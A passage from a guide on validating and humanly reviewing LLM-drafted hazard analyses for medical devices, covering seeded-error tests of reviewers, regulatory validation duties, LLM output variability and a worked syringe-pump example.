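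This arrangement could easily be changed so that people list hazards first. After the engineer corrects the description, three people could each write a hazard list from it while the tool prepares its own. The table compares the two arrangements for the 200-row pump analysis. The times are invented and assume that two reviewers each spend five minutes per row.

| | AI draft first | Human list first |
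|---|---|---|
| Steps | AI drafts, then two people review every row | Three people list hazards alone, the team merges their lists with the AI draft, then two people review every row |
| Time | About 33 hours | About 45 hours: 6 more for listing and 6 for merging |
| Missing items | Reviewers must notice gaps in a finished table | Each list can reveal gaps in the others, but shared gaps remain |
| Independence | Everyone starts from the draft | The hazard lists are independent, but the later row reviews are not |

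No study has compared these arrangements on the same device. There is fairly good evidence that having AI write the first draft saves time. It comes from the results for Fraunhofer's tool and the high ratings for time savings in Iyenghar's machinery study, although that study did not measure hours. The evidence favours having people start the analysis if the aim is to avoid missing items. Fraunhofer's tool fell short of experts working alone, while the LLMs in Nair and colleagues' study added to analyses that experts had already done.

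The extra 12 hours are therefore reasonable for a new device with serious hazards. A manufacturer that cannot spare 45 hours could keep the human lists and save time on the row reviews by using two reviewers only for rows where an error could do the most harm.

### Matching the depth of review to severity

A simple rule is to give the most thorough check to the rows with the most serious possible harm:

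| Worst credible harm | Review |
|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | Two people work separately, open every source and enter their own scores before seeing the tool's |
| Injury that needs treatment | One person opens every source |
| Minor or no injury | One person reads the row, and a random one in five gets a full check |

Severity should not be the only factor. A row should also move up a level if its evidence is hard to assess or the reviewer is unsure of the subject, in line with Sharpton and colleagues' advice. The rule also cannot guide the search for missing items, because they have no row and no score.

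Suppose the pump analysis has 40 top-level rows, 60 middle-level rows and 100 bottom-level rows. Two people each spend 15 minutes on every top-level row, while one person spends five minutes on each middle-level row and one minute on each bottom-level row, plus five minutes on each of the 20 sampled rows. The review takes about 28 hours, compared with 33 hours for two people to check everything equally, and about 70% of the time goes to the 40 most serious rows.

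Basing the depth of review on severity can fail if the tool also assigns the severity score, because a fatal harm mis-scored as minor would get the lightest check. The LLMs in the radiotherapy planning study scored severity higher on average than the experts did, but individual scores could still be far too low.

A person should therefore assign each row a level before seeing the tool's score. At half a minute per row, this adds about 1 hour 40 minutes and brings the total to 30 hours. The person should start from the hazardous situation and ask what it could lead to, because the tool may also have named too mild a harm. For example, the harm from a quiet alarm might be listed as "annoys staff", when a patient who depends on the drug could die if nobody hears it. Someone with clinical knowledge is more likely to recognise this. If the person and the tool disagree, the higher level should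 apply until the team resolves the disagreement.

People can misjudge severity too, and the random sample is only a partial safeguard. If three of the 100 bottom rows belong at the top, a sample of 20 has about a 49% chance of including at least one. If reviewers find one, the team should reclassify all 100, since the other two are probably still among the rows that nobody has fully checked.

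## Testing the tool and the reviewers before use and after changes

Every review plan depends on people catching a certain share of the errors. A manufacturer can measure that share before it relies on the review. Medical device rules already require manufacturers to validate the software in their quality management systems. Those rules focus on the software, but a useful test also covers the people who check its output.

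### The duty to validate software

ISO 13485 is the standard for quality management systems, the documented procedures under which a manufacturer designs and makes devices. Clause 4.1.6 requires manufacturers to validate software used in such a system before its first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software or its application (Rose, *Understanding QMS Software Validation Requirements in ISO 13485:2016*, 2018). A manufacturer that validated a drafting tool for infusion pumps and now wants to use it for ventilators has changed the application, even if the software is the same.

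The clause has legal force in the US because a federal regulation, 21 CFR 820.10, requires manufacturers to have a quality management system that complies with ISO 13485 (eCFR, *§ 820.10 Requirements for a quality management system*). If a manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally "adulterated", even if it has no physical fault, and the device and the people responsible are subject to regulatory action.

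Whether a general-purpose chatbot falls under this duty depends on its use. ISO's technical report on validation, *Medical device software* (2017), addresses any software used in device design and offers questions for deciding. Software falls under the duty if a failure or hidden flaw in it could affect the safety or quality of a device, or if it carries out an activity that regulations require. In doubtful cases, ISO recommends treating the software as covered. An LLM that drafts a hazard list meets the first test, since a hazard missing from the list may never get a risk control, but the same LLM used to polish an email does not.

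ISO uses "validation" for all the activities that build confidence that software is trustworthy, reliable and suited to its intended use. The manufacturer therefore has to write down the intended use first. For the pump tool, "Drafts candidate hazards, causes and scores from approved documents, for an engineer and a nurse to decide on" is a better description than "Performs hazard analysis" because it makes clear that the people are part of the process.

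### How FDA scales the effort to risk

The current US guidance is *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 3 February 2026. It replaced a version of 24 September 2025, which had "Quality System" in its title instead of "Quality Management System". The guidance is not binding. It lists AI and machine learning tools among the software to which manufacturers can apply its approach.

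The manufacturer first identifies the intended use of each software function, then its reasonably foreseeable failures, including unlikely ones, and their possible consequences. A function has a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Testing of such a function should be in proportion to the harm the device could do, while testing of other functions need only be in proportion to the risk to the process.

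The pump tool has functions of both kinds. If the function that sorts rows into a table fails, someone has to sort them again. If the drafting function omits an overdose hazard and nobody notices, the manufacturer may sell a pump without a dose limit. FDA points out that this analysis is separate from the one under ISO 14971. The manufacturer needs both, one for how the drafting tool could fail and one for how the pump could hurt someone.

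The guidance describes scripted and unscripted tests. In a scripted test, the tester follows written steps and compares the result with an expected one. Unscripted tests include error guessing, in which the tester uses knowledge of past failures to provoke new ones. FDA suggests considering more scripted testing where the process risk is high, but accepts that unscripted tests sometimes suit high-risk functions better. An LLM needs both kinds of test. A script can list the hazards that a draft has to contain, although it cannot specify the draft's exact wording. For error guessing, the tester could give the tool two documents that disagree about how often the seal leaks and check whether the draft mentions the conflict.

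FDA also lets manufacturers start from the supplier's validation work. The supplier of a drafting tool can show that the software stores each decision correctly, but the supplier has no information about how well this manufacturer's engineer and nurse check the rows.

### Why the test has to include the reviewers

Two FDA examples show how human review can affect the risk rating of a process. In the first, software orders materials for a production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. The manufacturer rates the process risk as intermediate because the person should reject any wrong materials before they compromise safety. In the second, the software also does the checking, and the process risk is high even though the ordering function is the same.

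A manufacturer could argue in the same way that its drafting tool is not a high process risk because a qualified person reviews every row. The guidance permits this reasoning and does not call for testing the reviewer. But the lower rating depends entirely on the review, and a manufacturer that has never measured how well the review works has little evidence for that rating. The comparison is also weaker for risk analysis, because someone who receives materials can compare the label with the order, whereas a reviewer has no such document for a hazard that the tool left out. Until the manufacturer has measured how well the review works, it would be safer to treat the drafting function as a high process risk.

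Testing the tool alone is still worthwhile, and there are good examples to follow. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract facts from public FDA documents and compared its answers with human annotators' answers. GPT-4.1 gave the same number of study sites as the annotators 82% of the time across 78 devices (95% confidence interval 74% to 91%). The human annotators agreed with one another 91% of the time on the same devices, so an LLM could hardly be expected to reach 100%.

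The study also shows two problems with reference answers. In one case the LLM disagreed with an earlier human annotation, and Li and colleagues inspected the case and decided that the LLM was right. A manufacturer should therefore check each apparent error before counting it against the tool. In another part of the study, annotators compared the LLM's codes for incident reports with those of the device's manufacturer, but only for reports on which the two disagreed. They preferred the LLM's event type 88% of the time. That comparison could not reveal errors that the LLM and the manufacturer both made.

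None of this tells a manufacturer how many of the remaining errors its reviewers would catch.

### Measuring the catch rate for wrong items

A seeded error is one that someone adds to the material on purpose to measure the catch rate. Suppose the pump manufacturer takes 100 rows from an older analysis that experts have already corrected. A colleague who is not one of the reviewers adds errors to 20 of them, covering the kinds that LLMs make, and keeps the answer key. The reviewers then work with their usual screen, documents and time limit. If two people normally review each row, two people should do so in the test.

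The manufacturer has to decide before the test what counts as catching an error. A reviewer who corrects the spelling in a row but misses its false citation has not caught the error. The manufacturer should also look separately at the errors that could hide serious harm, because a reviewer can do well overall by catching most of the minor errors but few of the dangerous ones.

If the reviewers catch 14 of the 20, their catch rate in the test is 70%. Their true rate could be quite different, because another 20 errors might have given 12 or 17. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured rate p, n seeded errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

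[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. In a pump draft with 20 wrong items, a catch rate of 85% would leave three and a rate of 48% would leave about ten. The manufacturer cannot tell from this test which is closer to the truth. More seeded errors narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
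|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

Reviewers who catch 30 out of 30 seeded errors could still have a miss rate near 10%. If their true miss rate were 9.5%, they would have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors approximates the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate after a perfect score. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, the reviewers would have to catch 59 out of 59.

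These calculations treat the errors as separate trials of similar difficulty. Two reviewers looking at the same 20 errors provide fewer than 40 separate trials, because an error that is hard for one is probably hard for the other.

The 80 unchanged rows show how often the reviewers reject valid items. If they reject four, the rate is 5%. The manufacturer should report this rate alongside the catch rate.

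One row in five is wrong in this test, which may keep reviewers more alert than they would be with a good tool. Lowering the rate to one row in 20 while keeping 20 errors would require 400 rows. At five minutes per row, that would take each reviewer about 33 hours, compared with a little over eight hours for 100 rows. A manufacturer could instead seed four errors in each of five ordinary reviews and combine the results. This takes less extra time and is more realistic, although the reviewers or the tool may change before the fifth review.

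The manufacturer should also set the pass mark before the test and, if the reviewers fail, change something before retesting them. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a team with a true catch rate of 60% has about a 13% chance of passing on one attempt and a 33% chance of passing at least once in three. Repeating the test until the team passes would therefore make a mediocre review look adequate.

### Estimating how many items are still missing

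Seeding can also test whether reviewers notice missing items. The colleague can delete ten known hazards from the test copy and count how many the reviewers put back. This gives a catch rate for known hazards, but not for hazards that nobody has ever listed.

For a new device, the manufacturer can make a rough estimate from two reviewers who search separately. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals they cannot see all at once. Suppose the first reviewer finds nine missing items, the second finds eight, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first one's nine, or two thirds. If the second reviewer finds two thirds of everything, the eight items on the second list are two thirds of the total, which makes 12:

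9 × 8 / 6 = 12

Together the two reviewers found 11 different items (9 + 8 − 6), so about one is still missing.

This estimate is unstable because the numbers are small. If the two lists had seven items in common, the estimated total would be about 10, the same as the number of items found. If they had four in common, it would be 18. Someone also has to decide whether "line blocked" on one list and "tubing occluded" on the other are the same item, and each such decision changes the estimate.

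A more serious problem arises if both reviewers have read the same AI draft. The method assumes that one reviewer finding an item does not make the other more likely to find it. But the draft draws both reviewers' attention to the same subjects and away from the same gaps. Their lists then overlap too much, and because the method divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low.

For example, suppose the draft omits 20 items. Ten are similar to rows already in the draft, such as another cause of a blocked line, and each reviewer finds 80% of these. The other ten concern home use, which the draft never mentions, and each reviewer finds only 10% of these. On average, each reviewer finds nine items, and 6.5 items appear on both lists.

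| | Estimate from the two lists | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the draft | About 12.5 | 20 |
| Found by at least one reviewer | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Still missing | About 1 | 8.5 |

The reviewers would stop searching with more than eight items still to find. Having both of them list hazards before they see the draft reduces this bias but does not remove it, because some hazards are harder for everyone to find, and two engineers with the same training will miss many of the same ones.

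The estimate can also be too high when reviewers look for different things, because their lists then overlap less. If a nurse finds nine dosing hazards, an engineer finds eight electrical ones, and only two are on both lists, the formula gives 36 hazards in total.

If the reviewers have similar backgrounds, it makes sense to treat the estimate as a minimum. The team should keep searching if the estimate is ten missing items, but an estimate of one is only weak evidence that the team can stop.

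### Seeding errors fairly and removing them safely

Seeding involves some deception, since the reviewers don't know which rows are false. The manufacturer can make it fair by telling them that it runs tests, why it runs them and who will see the results, without giving dates or details. It should use the results to improve the review, for instance by allowing more time, and keep them out of performance appraisals. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may start hunting for seeded errors or reject valid rows to be safe. In a small company everyone will know whose score it was, so it may be better to report only the team's result.

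A seeded error that gets into the real risk management file could hide a hazard and endanger patients, so the initial test should use a copy that is clearly marked and stored apart from the file. The copy also has to stay out of the documents the AI tool searches. Otherwise the tool could later retrieve a false probability and cite it as the company's earlier work.

Seeding errors in a live draft is more realistic and needs stricter control. The person with the answer key has to account for every seeded error before anyone approves the analysis. If four errors were seeded and the reviewers caught three, that person restores the fourth row to its original text and checks that the three corrections are right. Any hazard deleted for the test has to be restored. Reviewers may have changed other rows because of a seeded error, for example by merging a valid hazard into a seeded duplicate, so someone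 has to check those rows again. The software should block export while any seeded row remains open.

Nobody should falsify a source document for a test. To seed a false claim about leakage, the colleague can change the row and leave the test report as it is. The reviewer can then find the error in the normal way, and no false report remains in the company's records.

If a false row could lead a designer to remove a control before the review is over, it should go in a copy of the draft rather than the live version.

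### Warning signs between tests

The manufacturer can't run a seeded test every week, but the review software can record signs that the reviewers may have stopped checking, such as accepting nearly every row. If earlier drafts of 200 rows had about 20 wrong items and the reviewers catch 70% of them, they should normally object to about 14. A review with only two objections needs an explanation. The tool may have improved, or the reviewers may be checking less carefully, and the acceptance rate alone can't show which. Adding a few seeded errors to the next review, or having a second person check 30 accepted rows, can help the manufacturer find out.

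Implausibly short review times are easier to interpret. If opening the sources takes about five minutes per row, someone who approves 200 rows in 40 minutes has averaged 12 seconds per row and can't have opened most of the reports. Other possible signs of careless review are long runs of approvals at the end of a session, identical comments on different rows, and reviews that never add a missing item.

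Long review times prove much less than short ones, since a reviewer may leave a row open during lunch. If the manufacturer sets a minimum time per row, reviewers will learn to wait before they click. Review times are therefore better used as a reason to ask questions than as a target.

### When the same request produces different answers

All these tests rely on the tool behaving the same way when the manufacturer's engineers use it next month as it did during testing. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested how consistently commercial LLMs give the same answer to a repeated request.

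Suzuki built 70 prompts from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters. Each prompt contained one requirement, such as a minimum number of meters in a study, and the LLM had to assess whether the documents showed that the device met it. The LLM had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. In October 2026, Suzuki sent every prompt to each of 14 commercial deployments five times a day for two consecutive days. The deployments were seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each accessed through two routes.

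Suzuki asked for the least random settings that each deployment accepted. Even so, all 14 deployments returned different output for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. Ten of these changed a label within one day. The other two gave stable labels on each day but changed one or two between days.

The passages cited as evidence differed on more prompts than the label did in 12 of the 14 deployments, and on the same number in the other two. The table shows some of the results from the first day.

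| Model and route | Prompts (of 70) with a changed label | Prompts (of 70) with changed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude API | 13 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 |

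These counts of changed passages are low estimates because Suzuki treated two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by even one character. In about four fifths of the cases where a label changed, "Cannot determine" was one of the answers, so outright contradictions were less common, but they did occur. For a requirement of at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run and quoted a study with ten meters. In the next run, it answered "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study in the same document. The other three runs that day gave "Cannot determine".

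A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would have found a clear label with a real quotation. In a risk analysis, a reviewer can therefore approve a row on evidence that the tool would not have offered an hour later. This is another reason to check that the quoted passage both exists and is the right one.

Reducing the models' reasoning and shortening the prompts did not reliably make the output consistent. Suzuki reduced reasoning on the eight deployments that allowed it, and the number of prompts with changed labels rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own route, it rose from 14 to 42. Much shorter prompts, containing six retrieved passages, gave identical output within a day on only three deployments.

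Knowing the model's name was also not enough to predict its behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its cited passages on 11 prompts through one route and on only one prompt through the other, a difference too large to put down to chance. The difference in label changes, four prompts against none, could have been due to chance.

Suzuki also tested a system designed to be repeatable at every step, from reading the documents to writing the answer. It used an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on the company's own server, and returned identical output for all 70 prompts in all ten runs. With several requests running at once and the setting for repeatable processing switched off, the same model changed its full output on 58 prompts and its label on five. The setting made the work take 18% longer. The full system was repeatable only on fixed hardware. It gave identical results for 516 assessments of infusion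 pumps across four runs, but changed 34 of 776 labels for the glucose meters when run on a different model of graphics processor.

Suzuki works for GFLOPS, which sells the repeatable system, and is the inventor on a patent application for it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the results. The measurements of the commercial models are detailed enough for others to repeat, but the conclusion that manufacturers need systems of this kind calls for more caution. The study measures reproducibility, not accuracy. Suzuki acknowledges that a repeatable system can repeat a wrong answer exactly, so a deployment with no changed labels may have been wrong every time.

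Five identical runs are also weak evidence of stability. Suzuki calculates that they rule out only a chance above 45% that the output changes on a given run, for the same reason that 30 catches out of 30 do not rule out a miss rate near 10%. The task was only to choose between three labels. An LLM has far more freedom when it drafts a hazard list, so the lists may well vary more, but the study did not test this.

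Before anyone uses the tool, a manufacturer can measure how much its output varies. It could choose ten reference prompts about the pump and send each one five times on each of two days, giving ten drafts per prompt. Suppose a hazard involving a delayed alarm appears in four of the ten drafts for one prompt. If it is missing from a single draft after an update, that is almost no evidence of a change. If another hazard appeared in all ten drafts but is missing from all five drafts produced after the update, something has probably changed. The manufacturer needs the original drafts to tell these cases apart.

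### When to test again

Once the tool is in use, ISO's technical report on validation advises assessing each change for its effect on the intended use, the risk of failure, the measures that control that risk and the software's functions. For an AI drafting tool, human review of the output is one of those measures, so a change to the review can require a new test even if the software is unchanged.

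| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, provider, route or settings | The reference prompts, several times on at least two days, and then the seeded test if the drafts differ from before |
| Prompt template or the documents that the tool searches | The reference prompts |
| Type of device, users or place of use | Both tests, with new material |
| Reviewers, screen layout or time per row | The seeded test |
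| A complaint reveals a hazard that the review missed | The test for missing items, after finding out why people missed it |
| Nothing that the manufacturer knows of | The reference prompts, for example every three months |

The last row is there because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Suzuki cites earlier reports of this and advises manufacturers to test on several days and to check the quoted evidence as well as the label. A manufacturer can notice such a change only if it has recorded the tool's version, route and settings along with the earlier results. Providers also retire models, often with only a few months' notice, so a manufacturer that depends on one should plan the next round of testing before the old model is retired.

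The manufacturer should also retest the reviewers when the model improves, since they may relax as the drafts get better. But a small test will detect only a large decline in the catch rate. If the reviewers caught 14 of 20 seeded errors last year and catch 10 of 20 now, chance could easily explain the difference. The manufacturer would need more seeded errors to tell whether the catch rate had really fallen. In the meantime, it could have a second person check the rows with the most serious possible harm.

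If the reviewers clearly fail a new test, the problem may have begun at any time since they last passed. The manufacturer should then list the analyses the reviewers have approved since that date and recheck them, starting with those for devices already on sale.

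## Reviewing an AI-drafted hazard analysis: a worked example

Suppose a manufacturer changes the software of a syringe pump, an infusion pump in which a motor slowly pushes a syringe's plunger. The pump, its test results and the company's files are invented, and the case builds on an example by Gangopadhyay and colleagues. The facts about real pumps come from the FDA, published measurements and news reports.

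When something blocks the line to the patient, the pump's motor keeps pushing and the pressure rises. The pump sounds its occlusion alarm once the pressure reaches a threshold. Nurses have complained about false alarms, so the manufacturer raises the threshold from 300 to 400 mmHg. The new software also waits ten seconds before sounding the alarm, to ignore brief rises in pressure. An AI tool searches the company's approved documents and proposes six updates to the risk analysis.

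| Item | Proposed update | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More pressure builds up before the alarm, so a larger bolus (a sudden extra dose) reaches the patient when a nurse clears the blockage | Bench test of stored fluid |
| 2 | A kinked line stops the drug, and the alarm comes too late to prevent under-infusion | Software requirement for alarm timing |
| 3 | The new threshold prevents false alarms with thick fluids, so the estimated frequency of interrupted infusions can be halved | Bench test of false alarms |
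| 4 | Hazard: low blood pressure, pain and loss of sedation | Literature summary |
| 5 | Control for late alarms: add "Check the line regularly for kinks" to the instructions | Current instructions |
| 6 | Serious injury from an undetected blockage: P1 = 1 in 10,000 infusions, P2 = 0.001 | Pump logs for P1, none for P2 |

Several of these items involve serious injury, so an engineer and a neonatal intensive care nurse review them separately.

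### Checking the first five items

The engineer has to open the bench test to confirm that Item 1 is sound. In the test, the syringe and line stored 0.45 mL of fluid at the old threshold and 0.60 mL at the new one. The engineer asks whether the tester used the new software and the largest syringe that fits the pump. Syringe size matters because a larger syringe with a high threshold may release a larger bolus, according to FDA's *Syringe Pump Problems with Fluid Flow Continuity at Low Infusion Rates* (2016). The tester used both the new software and the largest syringe, so the engineer accepts the item.

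For item 2, the engineer searches the existing risk management file for "occlusion", "blocked", "kink" and "under-infusion". Row 31 already covers under-infusion from a kinked line, but it does not list the higher threshold as a reason for a late alarm. The engineer merges item 2 into row 31 by adding the new cause.

The merge also shows that the alarm test supporting row 31 used the old software, so the team has to repeat the test. If the engineer had deleted item 2 as a duplicate, row 31 would have kept a test result that no longer applied.

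Item 3 cites a real test with a suitable title, and the test did find fewer false alarms. But the tester used only saline, which is almost as thin as water. Gangopadhyay and colleagues suggest four ratings for a source: direct support, partial support, no support or contradiction. This test gives no support for a claim about thick fluids.

The claim is still plausible, because FDA notes that thick fluids such as lipids may need a different threshold to reduce false alarms. But the engineer rejects the claim, keeps the old estimate and asks for a test with a lipid solution. Limiting the claim to thin fluids would not justify halving an estimate that covers all fluids.

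The estimate matters because false alarms can affect treatment. 24x7, a medical equipment trade magazine, describes a fault in Smiths Medical's CADD-Solis pumps in which a false occlusion alarm could interrupt an infusion or delay its start. The company had not reported any injuries.

In item 4, the tool has listed harms as a hazard. The engineer asks what happens before the patient's blood pressure falls, and finds that the patient receives too little of a drug. FDA's 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* includes under-delivery and delay in a hazard it calls "infusion delivery error". Copying other terms from that guidance could cause confusion, because its tables also list "occlusion" and "failure to alarm" as hazards, whereas in ISO 14971 terms they are events that can lead to a hazardous situation.

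The engineer corrects the hazard and splits the item into two rows. In the first, a patient who depends on a drug to maintain their blood pressure stops receiving it, and their blood pressure falls. In the second, a patient stops receiving a sedative or painkiller and becomes distressed or feels pain. Each row gets its own severity and P2.

Item 5 lists a warning as the control where a design control may be possible. The engineer opens the software design and asks whether the pump could detect a blockage before the pressure reaches the threshold. Doesburg, Oelen and colleagues tested software that detects blockages from an unusual change in pressure instead of a fixed value in *Multi-infusion with integrated multiple pressure sensing allows earlier detection of line occlusions* (2021). At flow rates from 1 to 32 mL per hour, the software detected blockages after 0.4 minutes on average, compared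 with a calculated 7.4 minutes for a conventional alarm at 400 mmHg.

This was a bench experiment with tap water, so it does not show how often the software would raise false alarms on a ward. In two further runs, the software mistook a temporary rise in pressure for a blockage. The result still justifies a feasibility study. The engineer edits item 5 to make earlier detection the preferred control and keeps the warning as an addition. FDA recommends that manufacturers justify any alarm used as a control and address both false and missed alarms, so the feasibility study should measure both.

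### Checking the probability in item 6

For P1, item 6 cites an analysis of pump logs. The engineer opens the analysis and confirms that the analyst recalculated the figure for the new threshold. Item 6 gives no source for P2, so the engineer looks for evidence in the complaint files, which the tool could not search.

Over two years, the manufacturer confirmed 60 complaints about blockages that staff had not noticed in time. Six of the patients suffered serious injuries, which gives a P2 of 6/60, or 0.1. Hospitals use the pump for 500,000 infusions a year, so the expected number of injuries is:

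With the tool's P2: 500,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year

With the complaint data: 500,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.1 = 5 a year

The tool's figure amounts to one injury every 20 years. The manufacturer's risk management plan uses the same probability categories as the earlier pump example, "improbable" (less than 1 in 1,000,000 uses) and "remote" (up to 1 in 10,000). Under the plan, the risk of a serious injury is acceptable only if the injury is "improbable".

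| | P2 = 0.001 | P2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of injury per infusion | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected injuries a year | 0.05 | 5 |
| Category | Improbable | Remote |
| Evaluation | Acceptable | Risk control required |

The new P2 of 0.1 is a rough estimate. FDA warns that device reports cannot establish how often events occur, and the same caution applies to complaints. Staff are probably more likely to complain when a blockage injures someone, which would make the estimate too high. They may also fail to connect an injury with the pump, which would make the estimate too low.

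The engineer can test whether the first problem would change the evaluation. With a P1 of 1 in 10,000, about 100 such blockages should have occurred in two years, so about 40 did not lead to a confirmed complaint. If none of those 40 caused an injury, P2 would be 6/100, or 0.06, and the engineer would expect three injuries a year. This is still 60 times the tool's figure, and the category is still "remote".

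The engineer therefore changes the P2 for item 6 to 0.1 and cites the complaint analysis. Risk control is now required, which makes the feasibility study for item 5 more urgent.

### Searching for the missing item

None of the six items concerns very low flow rates. The nurse found this gap by searching for hazards before opening the draft.

The nurse started by listing the patients, drugs and flow rates the pump is used for, and asked what would happen in each case if the line became blocked. *Soundless Trouble*, a paper on a syringe pump malfunction, mentions flow rates from 0.2 mL per hour for concentrated drugs to 100 mL per hour for antibiotics. Bulmer (2023), in *Impact of intravenous line occlusions in PICU*, gives 0.5 mL per hour as typical for newborns.

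At such a low rate, the pressure takes a long time to reach the threshold. The delay is roughly the volume that the syringe and line can absorb divided by the flow rate. The bench test cited in item 1 contains the volumes for this pump:

| Flow rate | Alarm delay, old software | Alarm delay, new software |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mL per hour | About half a minute | Just under a minute |
| 5 mL per hour | About 5 minutes | About 7 minutes |
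| 0.5 mL per hour | About 54 minutes | About 72 minutes |

A newborn could therefore go without a drug for more than an hour before the pump gave any warning. The tool may have missed this because the alarm tests in its documents covered only rates of 5 mL per hour and above. The existing risk management file also omitted the hazard, although the old software already had a delay of nearly an hour.

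Published measurements suggest the estimate is realistic. At 1 mL per hour and a threshold of 400 mmHg, the calculated delay in Doesburg and colleagues' experiments was about 22 minutes with one brand of 50 mL syringe and 37 minutes with another. The formula gives 36 minutes for the invented pump. Butterfield and Sims (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of a Novel Digital Flow-Imaging IV Infusion Device*, measured two widely used pumps at 1 mL per hour. One took between 1.4 and 19 minutes to sound the alarm, depending on its threshold, and the other between 4.4 and 107 minutes.

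Next, the nurse searched the company's complaints. Searching by the complaint code for "occlusion" was not enough, because staff may not have realised that the line was blocked. FDA points out that clinicians may attribute the effects of uneven flow to the patient's illness, since the patients most at risk are already very ill. The nurse therefore also searched for "neonatal", "no alarm", "unstable" and "syringe still full". These searches found two complaints that the company had closed as "no fault found", both involving a pump running below 1 mL per hour.

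The nurse then looked for evidence outside the company. FDA's guidance recommends using literature, device reports, recall databases and user feedback on similar pumps. FDA received more than 300 reports associated with syringe pumps between March 2013 and July 2016, including failures to detect occlusions. Only 100 gave a flow rate, and most of those involved 5 mL per hour or less, with some as low as 0.06 mL per hour. Serious events associated with uneven flow included unstable blood pressure and signs of pain in critically ill infants. These reports do not provide a value for P1, but they are a strong reason to add the hazard.

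The search also found an article in ONS Voice, a news site for cancer nurses, about Baxter pumps that could appear to work normally despite a blockage between the fluid supply and the pump. The invented pump holds its drug in the syringe and has no such line, so the nurse noted the problem but left it out of the analysis.

The nurse wrote the missing item as a full chain of events. The line to a newborn becomes blocked during an infusion at 0.5 mL per hour, the pressure stays below the threshold for more than an hour, and the baby goes without a drug that maintains blood pressure, which could be fatal.

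When the reviewers compare their results, they also add a row about the bolus in item 1. That item is still correct, but 0.60 mL is 72 minutes' worth of drug for this baby, and all of it could arrive at once when someone clears the line. The severity and P2 for an adult would not apply.

### When the reviewers disagree

The engineer and the nurse agree that delayed alarms for newborns belong in the analysis but disagree about P2. The engineer puts it at 0.005 because these babies have continuous blood pressure monitoring, which should alert staff. The nurse puts it at 0.5 because the monitor responds only after the pressure has fallen, and staff may then treat the baby without checking the line.

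They use the same P1 of 1 in 10,000 until the team has analysed logs from low flow rates. The engineer's P2 gives a probability of death of 1 in 2,000,000, which is "improbable", and the nurse's gives 1 in 20,000, which is "remote". The plan accepts a fatal harm only if it is improbable and the benefits outweigh it, so the disagreement affects whether the risk is acceptable.

Each reviewer states what evidence would change their mind. Both want to know whether nurses would find the blockage before the baby's blood pressure became dangerous. Until they know, the higher estimate of P2 applies. They don't average the two estimates, because neither reviewer believes the result of about 0.25 and no evidence supports it. Letting the more senior person decide would be quicker, but seniority is not evidence about what staff do when a monitor sounds.

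The manufacturer tests this with ten neonatal nurses and a simulated patient. Four of them find the blockage too late. With only ten participants, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 69%, but even the lower end is far above the engineer's 0.5%. A dangerous fall in blood pressure is not always fatal, so P2 for death could be lower than 0.4. But it would have to be below 0.01 for the harm to count as improbable, and the engineer has no evidence that it is. The engineer agrees that the risk needs control.

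They still disagree about how to control it. The nurse wants a threshold of 100 mmHg at every flow rate, and the engineer expects this to bring back the false alarms. Butterfield and Sims support part of each argument. Very sensitive settings often cause false alarms, especially at higher flow rates, and clinicians respond by making the alarm less sensitive. The less sensitive setting then causes long delays at low flow rates.

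Using a threshold of 100 mmHg only below 2 mL per hour would avoid much of the problem. At 0.5 mL per hour, it would reduce the delay from about 72 minutes to 18. The setting could still affect many patients, since about 60% of the infusions in *Determinants of Intravenous Infusion Longevity and Infusion Failure*, a study of pump logs, ran below that rate. The manufacturer would first have to test the setting for false alarms, including with lipids.

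The medical director must decide whether 18 minutes is acceptable for a newborn, because no test can settle it. The director has this authority under the risk management plan and receives both reviewers' arguments. Disagreements between experts are common in safety analysis, so Gangopadhyay and colleagues advise recording them instead of hiding them. The director decides that 18 minutes is too long for drugs that maintain blood pressure and requires the earlier detection proposed under item 5 before the new software goes to neonatal units.

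Those units are already using pumps with a delay of about 54 minutes, so the manufacturer also has to assess the risk from the current software and decide what to do about pumps in use. It can immediately advise staff to use the smallest compatible syringe and short, narrow tubing, as FDA recommends for low rates. In Doesburg and colleagues' experiments, the calculated delay at 1 mL per hour was about 6 minutes with a 20 mL syringe and slightly shorter tubing, and 22 minutes with a 50 mL syringe of the same brand.

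## What the standard and the regulators require of human review

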